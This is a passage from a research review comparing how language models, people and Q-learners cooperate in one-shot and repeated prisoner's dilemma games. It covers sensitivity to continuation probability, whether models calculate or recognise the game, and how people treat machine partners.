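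In the one-shot games, five of the six models almost always defected. The sixth, GPT-4o from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of them. Earlier studies had found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. But two of the defecting models Tewolde and colleagues tested were not reasoning models, so a lack of reasoning no longer makes a model cooperative. The researchers speculate that developers now train all recent models, including those that don't reason at length, on reasoning written by other models.

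The same models mostly cooperated in the repeated version, which had a continuation probability of 0.80. The cooperation rate was about 10% in the one-shot game and 77% in the repeated one. These rates can be calculated from the average payoff across all pairings, because each cooperative choice raises the two players' combined payoff by one point.

This is strong evidence against the inability account for recent models, since they defect when there are no future rounds and mostly cooperate when there are. GPT-5.2 did both, and the same model almost never defected first against people, although Anwar and Georgalos let it reason for longer and used a different prompt.

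Inability explains GPT-4o's behaviour better, but not perfectly. In some of its explanations, the model identified defection as the better action but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

The models' explanations in the repeated game often referred to maximising their own payoff and to which strategy would be stable. Consistent with this, cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma rose to about 98% in a simulation where Tewolde and colleagues let models that earned more gradually replace those that earned less.

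Repetition did much less to promote cooperation in other settings. In a repeated public goods game with three players, the models achieved only a third of the possible gain from cooperation. When partners changed after every round in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell to about 40%, although each model could see how its new partner had behaved before. Cooperation is theoretically possible in that setting too, but only if players punish those who defected against someone else.

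### Changing the continuation probability

A finer test is to vary how likely the game is to continue. People and Q-learners cooperate more when another round is more likely, but several early language models hardly changed how often they cooperated.

In an earlier, 2023 version of their study, Kasberger and colleagues had two copies of GPT-3.5 play the same prisoner's dilemma as Q-learners and people. According to Anwar and Georgalos, the models cooperated at high rates, mostly by following tit-for-tat or always cooperating, and their behavior changed little with the continuation probability or the reward for cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos also report that the version of *Playing repeated games with large language models* published in 2025 found that GPT-4 did not respond to the continuation probability either. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were all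 more inclined to cooperate than the students in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment.

In *Time Without Death*, Liu (2026) compared a language model with a population of reinforcement learners (Q-learners) in which selection removed some policies and copied others. As the continuation probability rose from 0.50 to 0.90, the Q-learners' cooperation rose from 4% to 32%, while the language model cooperated almost 100% of the time at both values. Liu ran this comparison only three times and did not name the language model, so it is best treated as a pilot.

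Steady cooperation can be consistent with responding to incentives, because a player who calculates correctly can cooperate at every continuation probability above the threshold. Tewolde and colleagues found no clear difference in cooperation between continuation probabilities of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with rates between 77% and 86%. In their game, cooperation can be an equilibrium from 0.50 and is risk dominant from 0.67, so all three probabilities are above both thresholds.

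In the games with changing partners, when each model saw only its partner's own record, cooperation fell from 54% to 32% as the continuation probability rose from 0.70 to 0.90. This result is harder to reconcile with calculation, because a longer expected future should make cooperation more attractive.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) provides the most useful evidence because in one of its conditions, matches were too likely to end for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Payne and Alloui-Cros entered language models in tournaments against ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and told the models the chance that a match would end after each round. With their payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the continuation probability is at least 0.50.

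| Chance that the match ends after each round | Continuation probability | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed once the expected length of a match was too short to support it. Defection by its partners can't explain much of the fall. When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, which a model makes before its partner has done anything, so Gemini must have defected on its first move in almost every match.

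GPT-4o mini cooperated even more in the shortest matches, probably because it had little time to retaliate. The tournament gave strategies that scored well more places in the next phase, and GPT-4o mini had none left by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini adapted to the length of the game while OpenAI's model was comparatively rigid.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) also found that most of the models it tested cooperated more when future payoffs carried more weight, especially models designed for reasoning. It used a donation game, in which a player can give up something to benefit another, and set the weight on future payoffs (the discount factor) at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99.

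Models therefore differ in their sensitivity to the horizon, and experiments that stay above the threshold are likely to miss this sensitivity. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes a similar divide between providers as well as generations of models.

Keeping the same partner is another incentive to cooperate, because only a partner who returns can punish. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models with downloadable weights: Falcon, Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Phi. Fixed rather than changing partners raised cooperation among people but slightly lowered it among the models. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated almost constantly in both cases, so a habit of cooperating explains their behavior better than the incentive does. By contrast, the models that Tewolde and colleagues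 tested cooperated much less when partners changed.

### Calculation or recognition

Even a model that responds correctly to the horizon may be recognising the game and following advice from its training text, without calculating anything. That text probably contains many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, including the standard advice to defect in a single round and to play tit-for-tat in a long game.

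Liu tested this with a game in which the players knew in advance which round would be last. The language model tended strongly to defect near the end, with an effect of 0.89, compared with 0.16 for the Q-learners. Liu then removed the name of the game and gave the actions neutral labels, leaving the game unchanged. The effect fell to zero in all three runs. Liu concludes that the model had recognised the labelled game, because a player who had worked out that nobody can punish a defection in the last round would not need to know the game's name.

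The conclusion is plausible for that model but doesn't extend to every model. Akata and colleagues also used neutral labels, the letters F and J, and GPT-4 still didn't return to cooperation after the other player defected. The models in *CoopEval* defected in one-shot games without seeing the usual names. They may have recognised the pattern of payoffs or worked out that defection earned more whatever the other player did, which takes only two comparisons. Reasoning backward from the end of a long game takes more steps, so a model could make those comparisons and still fail to reason backward.

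Gemini's explanations show how hard it is to tell. In one match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, its explanation cited that chance as a reason to put short-term points first. A continuation probability of 0.75 is well above the threshold in that game, so the chance of ending was not by itself a good reason to defect. The explanation used the right information but did not compare it with the threshold. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that varying the horizon makes memorised answers less useful, but they used the game's best-known payoffs and usual letters, C and D.

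A better test would disguise the game and vary the continuation probability and the payoffs that set the threshold. A model that calculated would stop cooperating when the threshold rose above the continuation probability, while one that only recognised repetition would keep cooperating. People would be a useful comparison because their cooperation doesn't jump at the threshold either.

A model that recognises a one-shot prisoner's dilemma defects in it. But its behaviour depends on whether it identifies the game correctly, so a change of wording could make it switch between cooperating and defecting even if the incentives stay the same.

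### People who know their partner is a machine

What people are told about their partner can also change how they play. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing a bot. Participants did not overcome their bias against bots even after the bots had kept cooperating.

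In their 2024 online experiment, *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues likewise found that people cooperated less with a program that copied human choices than with other people. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues found that participants expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. This is evidence against the explanation that people cooperate less with machines because they expect them to defect.

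Karpus and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, found that participants in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, while participants in Japan cooperated with both equally. This difference is evidence against the idea that people everywhere defect against machines only because machines have no use for the money.

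Anwar and Georgalos found that students in Britain who could chat with their partners cooperated at least as much with GPT-5.2 as with each other. Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025) had also found that communication increases cooperation with language models in one-shot games.

It is uncertain whether there was a penalty without chat, because Anwar and Georgalos had no pairs of people who couldn't chat. They note that participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds, compared with 26% for such pairs in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment. But in that experiment, players received a wrong signal about each other's actions 10% of the time. With these errors, cooperating makes sense only if the chance of meeting a cooperative partner is at least about 40%, rather than about 27%, so we would expect players to cooperate less with any partner.

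The participants who couldn't chat learned to trust GPT-5.2 somewhat. The share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. That is still low, given that GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated in the first round and almost never defected first. Some participants may have doubted that it would cooperate, and others may have been willing to exploit it even at a loss to themselves.

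Chat could have helped with either problem. Participants could learn from GPT-5.2's stated rule that it would cooperate and punish defection, and their own promises may have made them reluctant to exploit it. Anwar and Georgalos propose asking participants how they expect the AI to play. If those who always defect expect it to cooperate, doubt about its cooperation can't explain their defection.
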